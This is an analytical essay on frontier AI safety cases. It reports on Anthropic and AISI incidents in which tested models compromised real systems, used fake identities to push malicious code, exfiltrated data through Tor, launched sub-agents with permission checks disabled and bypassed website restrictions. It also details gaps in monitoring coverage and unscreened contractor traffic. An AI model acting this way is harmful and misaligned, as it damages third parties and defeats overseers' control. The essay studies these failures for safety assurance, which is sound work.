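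Anthropic attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding with Irregular, but doesn't specify which company should have closed or checked it. Irregular ran the environment and was well placed to test it. But Anthropic relied on the environment being isolated when it switched the safeguards off, so it needed to see Irregular's evidence or test the connection itself. With a railway-style record that had a named owner, the two companies would have had to settle who was responsible before the first run. Anthropic has since said it is approaching the repairs as if it alone were responsible.

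Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* carries a correction saying that, according to Anthropic, the models did not "escape". Whether a model escaped affects the remedy, because a stronger virtual machine does not stop an attack sent over a network connection that someone left open.

In the Opus 4.7 incident, the container had direct internet access, so trying to connect from inside it would have exposed the problem immediately. The same test might not have worked for Mythos 5, which reached the internet with credentials it found during the exercise. To rule out that route, a tester would have had to try the machine the model started on and every other machine and credential it could gain access to.

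Anthropic might also have found the problem earlier by reviewing more transcripts. It monitored some high-risk tests live, but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. A random 10% sample would have missed all six harmful runs about half the time. A connection test avoids this sampling problem because it can reveal an open connection even if the model never uses it.

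The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* calls the case a problem in the evaluation supply chain, since one partner built all four environments. That is a reasonable reading of the four incidents, but Anthropic also found several misconfigurations when it reviewed its own recent internal tests. Models had used these misconfigurations, although none led to a compromise outside the sandbox. Anthropic would therefore still have needed to check the tests if it had brought them in-house.

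### Why the false statement in the prompt made things worse

The models' safety training could still have provided a second layer of protection by leading them to leave real systems alone. But Anthropic had passed on to them its own mistaken assumption that they had no internet access. A model that accepts this can infer that any machine it reaches is part of the exercise. The same mistake therefore opened the network and weakened the model's reason to be careful, so isolation and safety training could fail together, as the classifier and the human testers often did with Claude Code.

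It's less clear how much of the behaviour this explains. In July, Anthropic thought the models had attacked real targets largely because they believed the targets were simulated. By September, it regretted making such strong claims about what the models believed. It had found "biased reasoning", in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify continuing. When researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each tool result from the run in isolation, the copies judged 79% of the results likely to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly interpreted new evidence as pointing to real systems in only about 1% of its actions.

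Anthropic also replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with altered evidence. Hints that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge that it might be, but did not significantly change its actions. When Anthropic added a line stating outright that a host was on the public internet, the model never went on to upload the package by its original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do so. The false statement was probably not the only cause, but these replays suggest that a clear and true one would have helped.

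Anthropic tested new monitors that review a model's written reasoning after a run, but they missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to the same mistaken conclusion, that the environment was simulated. A monitor meant to catch a failed assumption needs evidence from outside the model's reasoning, such as network traffic records.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) sets out a new rule that testers should write "You should not access the internet" in prompts instead of "You do not have internet access". If the connection is closed, the wording makes little difference. If it is open by mistake, "You do not have internet access" is false and suggests to the model that real systems are fictional, while an instruction not to access the internet still applies. Anthropic also wants prompts to list the permitted targets and actions.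 The prompts in the four incidents did not specify which systems were in scope.

An instruction is still a weak barrier. Anthropic replayed the Mythos 5 run from points near its harmful actions and inserted a reminder to leave alone any system the task had not named. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, in 55% when one further turn of its own work came in between, and in 40% with three turns. Without a reminder, it never stopped. The incidents lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, so an instruction given only at the start could be far back in the model's context. An opening instruction might work better than these figures suggest, because the researchers inserted theirs after the model had committed to a course of action. Safety case authors could cite the instruction as a reason to expect fewer harmful attempts, but not as evidence of isolation.

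### AISI's test had internet access by design

AISI discovered an incident of its own on 28 July, with a different cause. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which seven models attempted hacking exercises on simulated networks. AISI had switched off the developers' hacking safeguards and deliberately allowed internet access, partly so that the agents could download tools. In ten runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press for its approval. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

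The virtual machines kept the agents away from AISI's other systems, and no agent tried to break out. A network test would have shown the open connection that AISI intended. The faulty premise was AISI's judgement that the value of open access justified its risk. AISI had made that judgement for earlier models and acknowledges that it did not revisit it quickly enough as capabilities advanced. AISI also had not specifically told the agents to avoid deceiving people, because it was not clear that models with safety training needed that instruction. It was therefore relying partly on the models' good behaviour, and its experience of that behaviour came from less capable models.

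Irregular or Anthropic could have tested for an open connection in minutes, but AISI had no equally quick way to test how a new model would use the internet. AISI needed an invalidating condition, meaning a stated event after which it could no longer rely on its earlier judgement. One such condition might have been "Permission to use the open internet lapses when we test a more capable model, until someone reviews the risk again." Nuclear rules for plant changes work in much the same way.

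The open network also connected runs that should have been separate. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, along with accounts and files that later agents found and used. The rate of nine runs in 43 is therefore not a reliable estimate of how often Mythos 5 would behave this way on its own.

AISI's prompts contained a mistake too. In some runs, the agent wrongly believed that it could solve the task only by going beyond the intended scope. AISI suspects that near-impossible tasks encourage agents to do this, but agents also went beyond the scope in runs where they had the correct instructions.

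The activity began on 25 July. AISI's security team noticed it three days later, when general monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. AISI stopped the runs within about an hour. It is now adding live monitoring of the tests themselves and finer controls on network access, and will require a justification each time it allows agents onto the internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), such access is no longer standard in AISI's cyber tests.

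### Checking the assumption and limiting the damage

Anthropic conceded in August that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It paused its external cyber tests of unreleased models, and briefly its internal ones, while it added others. It also asked every organisation that tests unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards to commit to a set of practices. The measures do different jobs:

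| Measure | What it does about a failed assumption |
|---|---|
| Before every evaluation, verify that the environment can reach only the service that runs the model | Tests the assumption |
| Have the model try to escape beforehand, under close supervision and without internet access | Tests the assumption against the model that will be inside |
| Move high-risk internal tests to stronger isolation | Makes a break-out less likely |
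| Confirm that the task can be solved | Gives the model less reason to look outside |
| Phrase limits as instructions | May limit the damage |
| Check actions live, block attempts to escape or use unexpected internet access, end the task and alert a person | Limits the damage and reveals the failure |
| Review transcripts afterwards | Finds harm that has already happened |

The check before every evaluation addresses the July failure most directly, but it shows only that the network was closed at the start, and somebody could change a setting during a 34-hour run. The live classifier covers the rest of the run. Together they come close to supporting an envelope-constrained claim, in which the system detects that it has left its safe conditions and stops.

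Having the model attack its own sandbox is useful because a sandbox that contained one model may not contain a more capable one. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had left a sealed environment by exploiting a previously unknown flaw. This disclosure prompted Anthropic's review.

Anthropic reports that its new live monitors reliably catch the behaviour seen in the incidents, but it built them after the incidents, so unfamiliar attacks would be a harder test. Newer models also behaved better in a simulated version of the exercise. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Even if the lower rate carries over to real systems, it is far too high to leave the network open and rely on the model.

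The practices for partners are conditions of use, and a partner's promise to follow them is not evidence that it has done so. Anthropic would need the result of the connection test for each environment, preferably before giving the partner access to a model without safeguards.

In October, Anthropic also restricted tests with intentional internet access. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes, for example, Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website and bypassing restrictions on data that required a token or a fee. Anthropic judged that these actions had minimal effects and were much less severe than the earlier incidents. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that the company cut live web access for its internal evaluations. Europa Press' *Anthropic desconecta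 de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026) reports that the cut will last until Anthropic can guarantee control of its agents.

This suspension removes the risk from deliberate internet access, as at AISI, but only if the connections are actually closed. It would not have prevented the incidents disclosed in July, because those environments should already have been offline. More of Anthropic's tests now depend on the assumption that failed in those incidents, that the environment is offline, so the check before each test matters more. The suspension also covers only evaluations, and Claude took some of the unintended actions during Anthropic's internal use.

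## Anthropic's risk reports and a deployment they left out

Rules for evaluations don't cover the other things a developer does with its models, such as training them, using them for everyday work and paying contractors to rate their answers. Anthropic tries to cover more of these activities in its risk reports, which are the nearest thing to working safety cases for frontier models. The reports contain claims, evidence and an overall judgement of risk. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its rules for managing catastrophic risks, includes sections on the reports' scope, timing and external review.

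### Which later models the pilot covered

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) released *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* in October 2025 as practice for reports that the policy might later require. The report covers "sabotage", meaning autonomous actions by a misaligned model that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic concluded that the risk from Claude Opus 4 was very low but not negligible.

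Anthropic (2025) designed the full report's argument to also cover later models with similar capabilities and risk profiles, and listed the conditions for this in a closing section. It left out most of the evidence gathered after Opus 4's release because a newly trained model would have no such record. Anthropic found that Opus 4.1 met the conditions and that Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 did not.

The argument has four main supports, and Anthropic warns that substantially weakening any one could substantially increase the risk. The last column of the table gives invented examples of how a later model might weaken them.

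| What the argument relies on | Evidence for Opus 4 | A change that would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| The model is unreliable at highly complex tasks, and can't reliably hide what it is doing | It makes clear errors on tasks needing more than tens of minutes of independent work, and left evidence in sabotage tests | The new model works alone for a day and leaves no trace of a hidden task |
| It has no consistent, coherent dangerous goals | An alignment audit and monitoring | The new model behaves well only when it recognises a test |
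| It resembles earlier models | Experience with those models | Anthropic trains the new model in a very different way |
| Monitoring and security limit what it can do | Safeguards that Anthropic calls incomplete but nontrivial | Staff use the new model where the monitors don't run |

Anthropic describes two ways in which Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 differed from Opus 4. They showed signs of recognising when they were being tested, which Anthropic took as a warning that models might soon subvert its assessments. Anthropic had also moved away from training that may have discouraged models from revealing harmful information in their written reasoning, so that it could rely more on that reasoning as evidence. Even an improvement like this can make a model less similar to the one the evidence describes.

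The pilot isn't evidence that a model outside the conditions is safe, though such a model isn't necessarily more dangerous. Anthropic had already released both excluded models when it published the report, so its customers were using models that the argument didn't cover.

### Training, evaluation and internal use

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in April, covers Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic used this model heavily itself but gave only a few customers access, so it left out risks that depend on use outside the company. The update divides the remaining safeguards by setting:

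| Setting | Isolation and blocking | Monitoring and review |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Sandboxing | Screening of training tasks beforehand, then monitoring of the training itself |
| Evaluation | Sandboxing | Automated monitoring after the event |
| Internal use | Sandboxing and blocking classifiers | Automated monitoring after the event, and AI-assisted review of code changes |

A safeguard listed in the table doesn't necessarily cover every session. For example, screening caught many faulty training tasks but missed some that Anthropic then trained the model on. Anthropic also said it aimed to monitor internal use more widely. Three days after publication, it clarified that the attackers who tested its training monitor had attacked one key component, not the whole system.

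The argument for internal use relies less on isolation than the arguments for the other two settings do. Mythos Preview couldn't manage access controls, but it had the opportunity to perform most of the harmful actions Anthropic considered. Anthropic therefore concluded that the limits on the model's access weren't enough on their own to rule out any of the routes to harm. Anthropic also had to show that the model was unlikely to attempt these actions, and that somebody would probably notice if it did.

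The second of these depends on how much activity the monitors review. The August *Risk Report* (2026) has an appendix on this, and the security blog ai.rud.is, in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), reproduces the coverage figures:

| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Responses with extended reasoning, from common agent software | Response only | All |
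| Responses with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | Response only | 5% |
| Tool calls with significant effects, from common coding-agent software | Prompt and response | 25% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and response | 0.2% |
| Everything else | Prompt and response | 0.02%, inconsistently |

A second stage filters out false alarms and passes about 50 cases a week to researchers. Sampling rates differ greatly between the rows, so the statement "Anthropic monitors internal use" can describe very different levels of coverage. If an agent made 20 harmful tool calls and the monitor sampled calls independently, it would have a 99.7% chance of sampling at least one of them at a 25% rate, but only about a 4% chance at a 0.2% rate.

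These percentages also apply only to traffic that reaches the monitoring system. According to ai.rud.is, an Anthropic employee whose AI use the company didn't log gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start other agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted many computing jobs. Anthropic found out because the jobs disappeared. It believes that agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

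Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping their permission checks. Its after-the-fact monitoring still doesn't cover every employee or all use of sensitive clusters. A safety case that cites the table therefore also needs an estimate of how much activity is missing from it.

### Eleven months without biological classifiers

A much larger gap affected Anthropic's protections against biological weapons. Since May 2025, Anthropic has released its more capable models with blocking classifiers, which screen conversations and are meant to stop a model from helping anyone make such a weapon. But until April 2026, the classifiers didn't run on any traffic through the platforms where contractors talk to the models and rate their answers. Citing the August report, The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters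 off* reports that roughly 50,000 people had access and produced about 133 million exchanges. Most of these people could hold open-ended conversations instead of only rating fixed answers.

The cause was a software flag meant only for internal use. It turned off both the blocking and the record of what the classifiers would have flagged. Staff who looked for flagged conversations would have found none, whether or not a contractor had asked about anything dangerous.

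The contractors' employers had vetted them, but Anthropic concedes that many of those companies couldn't have screened out even the less capable type of attacker in its threat models. It thinks such a person could probably have got a job with one of them before April 2026. A red-teaming job, in which contractors deliberately try to get harmful answers, would have been enough.

Anthropic then searched for misuse. Claude Sonnet 5 reviewed every message that people had sent through the platforms during the period, with instructions to flag harmful biological content:

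| Transcripts flagged as high risk | Number | Read by staff |
|---|---|---|
| From Anthropic's own teams, using the same systems | 757 | No reading reported |
| From contractors' red-teaming exercises | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| From everyone else | 62 | 62 |
| Total | 1,197 | 92 |

Staff found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have served either harmless or harmful purposes. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased the real risk, partly because most of the conversations were short and help with a weapon would take weeks of sustained work.

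The search is good evidence that misuse wasn't common, but weaker evidence against a rare, careful attacker. Anthropic named red-teaming as a route an attacker could use, yet staff read only 30 of the 378 transcripts from that work. If 36 of the 378 had been malicious, a random sample of 30 would have had about a 1 in 20 chance of missing them all. The length of each conversation also matters less if one person can hold many. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic makes a similar point elsewhere in the report, where it says it needs to keep customers' data for 30 days to detect dangerous work spread over many requests. Grouping the contractors' conversations by person would make the search more convincing.

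Anthropic also corrected its February rating of the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons. It had rated that risk "very low but not negligible" in the February *Risk Report* (2026), and now says it was low. Anthropic wrote that the earlier report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", and that the discovery suggests "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

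That admission is probably more important than the change of rating. The search for misuse covers only these platforms, not others that Anthropic may have overlooked. In April, an outside tip revealed another problem. A few contractors of the same kind had exploited a flaw to get an access key and used models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks those models included Mythos Preview, again without blocking classifiers for biology. Anthropic ended the access within 90 minutes of learning about it.

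### Why checking the assumptions would not have found it

In the July cyber tests, the assumption that the models had no internet access was false. The problem with the contractors' platforms was different, because the February report did not mention them. An inspector could have confirmed that every assumption in that report was true of the environments it described without ever looking at the contractors.

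The author shows that the model is acceptably safe in every environment the safety case lists, but wants to conclude that it is safe in every environment where people use it. That follows only if the list includes all of those environments. Even thorough checks of the assumptions for each listed environment can't establish that the list is complete, because an omitted environment has no assumptions to check. Rushby's example of the aircraft component depended on the same kind of completeness.

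The scope of the February report made the omission more serious. Anthropic described it as an assessment of the company's activities "as a whole", including models it ran only internally. The appendices include a list of every Claude model, but none of their visible titles suggests a similar list of where the models are used. A complete list of models could still omit the platform, because the contractors were using models already listed.

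Anthropic also listed manual vetting of users exempt from the classifiers as a protection. The contractors were exempt in practice, but only their employers had vetted them. Even if Anthropic's vetting had worked perfectly for everyone who applied for an exemption, it would not have covered the contractors.

Anthropic could have avoided the contradiction by rating only the risk from its public products. That narrower claim would not have covered the contractors, and readers could have asked who was responsible for them. But a set of narrow claims supports a claim about the whole company only if someone also shows that together they cover every deployment.

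An investigator looking for a missing environment needs records that don't come from the safety case. The servers that run a model handle every request, including those from platforms people have forgotten. Comparing the number of requests the servers answer with the number the classifiers screen would reveal unscreened traffic. The contractors' 133 million exchanges come to about 400,000 a day. The flag existed for internal use, so some unscreened traffic would have been legitimate, and the investigator would also have to find out which accounts were sending it. Payment records and lists of access keys could also help identify a missing environment.

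Contractors on these platforms were being paid to ask for harmful answers, so a working classifier should have flagged some of them. After eleven months without a single flag, a broken classifier was a more likely explanation than 50,000 people never setting it off. But to notice the problem, somebody had to know that the platforms existed and expect flags from them, and a list of known environments would have made that much easier.

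Lists of threats have the same problem. In the August report, Anthropic breaks its argument about misalignment into eight claims, including that its "threat modeling is sufficient". It assesses eight routes to catastrophe, such as a model copying itself outside the company or planting back doors in code. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, finds the list useful but doesn't accept that ruling out these eight routes rules out all others. Developers design their defences with the listed routes in mind, so success against those routes is poor evidence that the defences would stop an unexpected one.

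Mowshowitz is right about the logic, though no author can list every possible threat. Anthropic at least states the claim about threats openly enough for critics to attack it. Environments are easier to list, because a company can count its servers, accounts and access keys. A matching claim, "this report covers every environment in which anyone uses our models", would have given a reviewer in February a reason to look for the contractors.

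### A rule that asks when the justification stops holding

The rule that comes closest to requiring developers to state invalidating conditions is in the safety and security chapter of the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. The code is voluntary, but developers who sign it can use it to show that they meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act. Measure 7.2 requires signatories to report, for each covered model, why they consider its systemic risks acceptable and under what reasonably foreseeable conditions that justification would no longer hold.

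Measure 7.6 requires signatories to update the report when they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the justification. Examples include the occurrence of a listed condition and a change in how people use the model or in the systems that contain it. For an agent, moving to a platform without a sandbox could count as such a change.

Anthropic's April update has a section on observations that could change its risk assessment, which is close to what the code specifies. The code's wording is stricter, because Anthropic can later decide that an observation that "could change" its assessment hasn't done so. The code is looser than a US reactor licence, which sets specific tests, actions and deadlines.

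The words "reasonably foreseeable" also limit how much the code can help with a missing environment, because an author who has forgotten the contractors' platforms won't foresee a failure there. A more general condition avoids this problem: "The justification lapses if we find any use of the model that the classifiers did not screen and that nobody had approved." Like the default shutdown rule for reactors, it covers situations that nobody listed, but somebody still needs to compare the traffic records often enough to find the missing platform.

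### What outside reviewers could see

METR has reviewed several of these reports, with varying levels of access. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts and other material, and asked METR whether the redactions were appropriate. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), on Claude Opus 4.6, found that the report generally represented its evidence clearly, but that more analysis would have improved some parts.

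METR was more critical of the February report's section on AI automating research and development. METR (2026) published two versions of its review, because it expected Anthropic to revise the report, and recommended that readers use the original. In the updated version, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR still didn't think the report adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low. A reviewer can criticize the argument this way after reading the report closely, but finding an omitted platform requires access to the company's systems, or at least to somebody who knows them well.

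Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the misalignment section of the August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version and call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. Reviewers in this position can test whether the conclusion follows from the stated coverage, but they have to take the coverage largely on trust. Another kind of review tests whether a safeguard works as described. In separate work in February and March, according to ai.rud.is, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring system and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has fixed.

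Outside evaluators' access improved in October. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. It was also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting company Accenture. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on extensive non-public data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold by then.

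These METR reviews concern misalignment, sabotage and automated research, but the contractor gap was in the section on biological weapons. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, can request an external review of a whole risk report. Mowshowitz points out that it hadn't done so for the August report.

Anthropic asked Claude Mythos 5 to review its assessment of misalignment. The model had access to internal messages, documents and code, so in principle it could have compared the draft with what the company did. The Next Web reports that the review took 24 minutes. The model judged the draft largely faithful, but said one part was more reassuring than the record supported and objected to the complete redaction of an informative incident. Anthropic accepted the criticisms as fair. A review by one of the models under assessment isn't independent, but this one shows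 how much a reviewer can add by having access to more than the report.

Wider access for reviewers doesn't necessarily give the public more evidence. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR reports that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other AI developers move faster. A customer whose safety case depends on a supplier's could therefore rely on METR's judgement, but could check only part of the evidence behind it.

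## A robotics firm's safety case for a coding agent it did not build

A company that buys access to a model usually has less evidence than the developer's reviewers, but it still has to decide whether its own use is safe. In August 2026, Barrett and colleagues worked through such a decision for RobotCorp, a fictional company whose robots work beside people in car factories and biology laboratories. Its chief executive wants a coding agent based on Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 to speed up work on the robots' software. A bad change to that software could injure someone in a customer's factory years later.

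Four researchers played the safety experts and decision-makers over 12 weeks. They focused on scheming, which they define as intentionally and covertly pursuing an objective that conflicts with RobotCorp's intentions. They chose Gemini 2.5 because RobotCorp might be able to reuse the safety argument about scheming that DeepMind had already published for it.

### What RobotCorp vouches for

The study's system-in-context description separates what RobotCorp must show to be safe from what it merely relies on:

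| Part of the description | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Inside the assured boundary | The agent as RobotCorp has configured it, the checks on its code, physical protections in the robots, and monitoring of its activity on other company systems |
| Relied on but not assured | Gemini 2.5 as supplied, the internet, RobotCorp's corporate functions, laws and regulation, and the decision-maker |
| Left out or left to other safety cases | Harm from malicious people, the agent's honest mistakes, and a full assessment of RobotCorp's cybersecurity |
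| May change while the claim lasts | The model version, the scaffold (the software connecting the model to its tools) and the agent's permissions, if RobotCorp repeats its validation after each change |

RobotCorp can test how its configured agent behaves, but it can't vouch for how Google trained the model.

The boundary was much narrower at first, and the team couldn't make a convincing case for the agent within it. They then added the software development process and the robots, which gave RobotCorp more places to stop a harmful change but also more to prove.

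The last row leaves a gap because an agent may become more capable as it accumulates context and grows familiar with the code, even if its model version, scaffold and permissions stay the same. Nothing would then trigger a new validation, so the researcher responsible for the system description listed this as a point of low confidence. RobotCorp could close part of the gap by also repeating the tests after the agent has done a fixed amount of work.

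### The top claims

The main claim is that the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over three months. The team divides that allowance by cause:

- **Human malice:** less than 1 in 20,000, argued in a separate safety case.
- **The agent's mistakes:** less than 1 in 40,000, also argued separately.
- **Scheming by the agent:** less than 1 in 40,000, either through the robots' code or through direct action on RobotCorp's own systems.

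The three allowances add up to 1 in 10,000. If a harm has several causes, the team assigns it to the dominant one to avoid counting it twice, but they haven't tested this rule on mixed cases.

The division of the scheming allowance doesn't yet work. The draft assigns the full 1 in 40,000 to the robots' code and gives no figure for action on company systems, so any risk from such action could take the total over the limit.

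Unacceptable harm means a loss of more than $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty. Read literally, this definition excludes an accident that injures one worker but kills no one. RobotCorp's general requirements call for a very low risk of physical harm to employees, so it probably needs correcting.

### Why DeepMind's argument did not transfer

Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published their argument in 2025. They claimed that a model in a given deployment "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), by a team that included Barrett and Bloomfield, sets out the reasoning, which runs roughly as follows:

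1. Ordinary oversight of employees stops all but the most skilled people from causing severe harm.
2. A misaligned model under comparable oversight would therefore need to match the best humans at stealth. It would also need basic situational awareness, meaning some grasp of what it is and where it is running.
3. Gemini 2.5 Pro's test results show that it lacks at least one of these abilities.
4. It therefore can't cause severe harm.

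The argument differed from what RobotCorp needed in several ways:

| | DeepMind's argument | RobotCorp's need |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | "Internal deployment" | Product development at a customer |
| Harm | "Severe", with no threshold; the reviewers assumed losses above $1 billion or at least 100 deaths | Losses above $10 million, or any death |
| Oversight | The developer's own | RobotCorp's |
| Period | The model's immediate successors, within four months | Three months, with a new validation after each update |

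The reviewers couldn't even tell whether "internal" meant DeepMind or the whole of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. They also couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the argument to approve a deployment or had only published it as research. If it was only research, some of the gaps are easier to excuse, but a customer still couldn't rely on the argument.

The biggest obstacle was that DeepMind's argument depended on oversight. DeepMind presented it as an inability argument, which should hold wherever the model runs, but its first two steps rely on people watching the model. Barrett and colleagues therefore conclude that it was really a control argument. RobotCorp can buy access to Gemini, but that access doesn't include DeepMind's oversight.

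The reviewers also found little support for the first step. They cite two accidents in which a single faulty change got through ordinary controls without anyone hiding it. In 2012, a bad software deployment cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million within 45 minutes. In 2024, a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, with estimated losses of $2 billion or more in the UK alone. Knight Capital's loss is below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold, so it is weaker evidence against DeepMind's claim than the CrowdStrike failure, but both losses far exceed RobotCorp's limit.

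RobotCorp's first draft inherited the assumption that oversight works as well on AI as on people. The team withdrew this assumption because nobody had stated it in a form that measurement could test, but kept a record of it so later readers could follow the decision. They left the rest of the inability argument in the draft as extra support, although they acknowledged that this was inconsistent and expected to delete that argument too.

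### Evidence RobotCorp would have to gather itself

The replacement claim is that RobotCorp's own checks stop at least a stated share, *E*, of harmful changes before they enter the shared code, without raising more false alarms than the programmers can handle. The team assumes that the agent writes code at least as well as RobotCorp's best reviewer and can read the whole review process, but can't alter the systems that run the checks. The last assumption is about isolation, so RobotCorp would have to test it on the machines it uses.

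| Control | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Every change must match an approved requirement or request | How often the gate lets through planted changes that match nothing |
| Several tools check each change by different methods | Whether the tools tend to miss the same faults |
| A further analysis covers the agent's whole history of changes | Detection and false-alarm rates on planted examples |
| Two people review safety-related changes, at first without the agent's explanation | A trial comparing reviewers who see the explanation with reviewers who don't |
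| After confirmed scheming, RobotCorp suspends the agent and quarantines its work | A timed exercise that starts with a real alarm |

RobotCorp also plans protections in the robots that don't depend on the code being correct, including independent safety monitoring and physical limits that software can't override.

The team hasn't gathered any of this evidence or set a value for *E*. A rough calculation shows how high *E* might need to be. Suppose a scheming agent makes one serious attempt in three months, and the robots' physical protections fail to contain one harmful change in 100. To keep the risk below 1 in 40,000, the checks could miss at most one attempt in 400, so *E* would have to be at least 99.75%. To show this with 95% confidence, RobotCorp would need to plant about 1,200 test changes and catch every one. The calculation also assumes that the checks and the physical protections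 fail independently, and that the planted changes resemble real ones.

An agent that writes code may also write some of the evidence about that code. The draft therefore gives no weight to the agent's own tests and descriptions until an independent check confirms them. It also bars the agent from the safety case and the review process, but so far only by policy. RobotCorp would still need a technical limit to enforce this, and monitoring to show that the limit works.

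Because so much evidence was missing, the team narrowed the decision from general use of the agent to use by the product development team only. RobotCorp would first decide whether to pay for the controls and tests, then decide on deployment at a later review. This is a sensible way to handle an unfinished safety case, but the study doesn't compare the cost of the controls with the expected gain in productivity, and RobotCorp would need that comparison before investing.

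### Slow responses, new versions and shipped code

Suspending the agent after detecting a problem does little if the harm has already happened, so RobotCorp runs its main checks before a change is merged into the shared code. If a later check finds a problem, staff trace everything the agent has contributed since the last version known to be clean and remove it from every build until they have rechecked it. Builds can still contain the faulty code between the merge and its removal.

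The agent could also become more capable within the three months. After any change to its model, scaffold or permissions, the agent may propose code but not merge it until RobotCorp has repeated the validation. The main claim can then still hold after an update, provided that RobotCorp learns of the update before the agent merges anything.

Suspending the agent has no effect on robots that customers already own. Confirmed scheming would trigger an audit of every shipped version containing the agent's work, and a recall if the audit failed. Until then, customers would depend on the earlier checks and the physical protections. The researcher responsible for the system description wasn't sure that audits and recalls would work at scale. The team accepted that doubt for the funding decision but not for deployment.

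The three-month limit can also make the risk look smaller than it is. The team counts harm over the whole life of any product containing the agent's code. If RobotCorp renewed the claim every three months for ten years and only just met the limit each time, the total chance of unacceptable harm would be about 1 in 250.

### What customers need from developers

Barrett and colleagues conclude that customers need component safety cases for the models they buy, and that frontier developers don't supply them. Developers' own risk reports don't fill the gap, since they mainly assess the developer's activities and not a customer's robots. The study recommends that developers provide:

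- conditions of use, on the model of railway application conditions;
- known ways in which the model can fail, so that customers don't have to work them out for themselves;
- capability test results for an identified configuration, in a form that customers can use when deciding how capable an adversary to plan for.

The RobotCorp trial supports the recommendation but can't show how widespread the problem is, because the team tried to reuse only one argument. That argument wasn't written for customers, so it is unsurprising that it failed as a component. Still, the trial identifies specific information that RobotCorp lacked, most of which only the developer could provide.

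Even a good component case would leave RobotCorp with much of the work of making its safety case. The study expresses doubt that inability arguments will remain viable for the most capable models, and it identifies no component case showing that a model is safe everywhere because it is aligned. A developer could still supply useful limits and test results, but RobotCorp would have to show that its own controls work.

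*Clear, Compelling Arguments*, the March 2026 critique of frontier AI safety cases by Feakins and colleagues, objects to proposals for separate cases covering stages such as pretraining, because decisions at one stage affect the others. It accepts component-level analysis within a case for the whole system. RobotCorp's experience fits both points, since DeepMind's claim lost an essential premise once the team separated it from DeepMind's oversight.

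The critique also casts doubt on the main reason for using safety cases in AI, their success in other industries. If AI developers adopt the name without the methods, that success is no longer evidence that their safety cases will work. RobotCorp partly avoids the critique's objection to safety cases that start only at deployment, because its team's doubts led it to change the planned robots and the development process. But RobotCorp can't change how Google trained Gemini, so the two companies would have to divide the work of assuring the agent's safety over its whole life.

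Feakins and colleagues also ask when a known fault becomes a hazard if AI safety cases count only catastrophes, such as billions of dollars in damage. RobotCorp avoids this difficulty by setting a threshold that suits its own business.

### When a safety case becomes paperwork

Some critics think that safety cases encourage people to produce persuasive documents instead of finding out whether a system is safe. Feakins and colleagues call the result "paper safety", citing the official review of the 2006 loss of a British Nimrod military aircraft. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argues that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case involves collecting evidence throughout development, starting with a list of hazards and recording what the developer did about each one.

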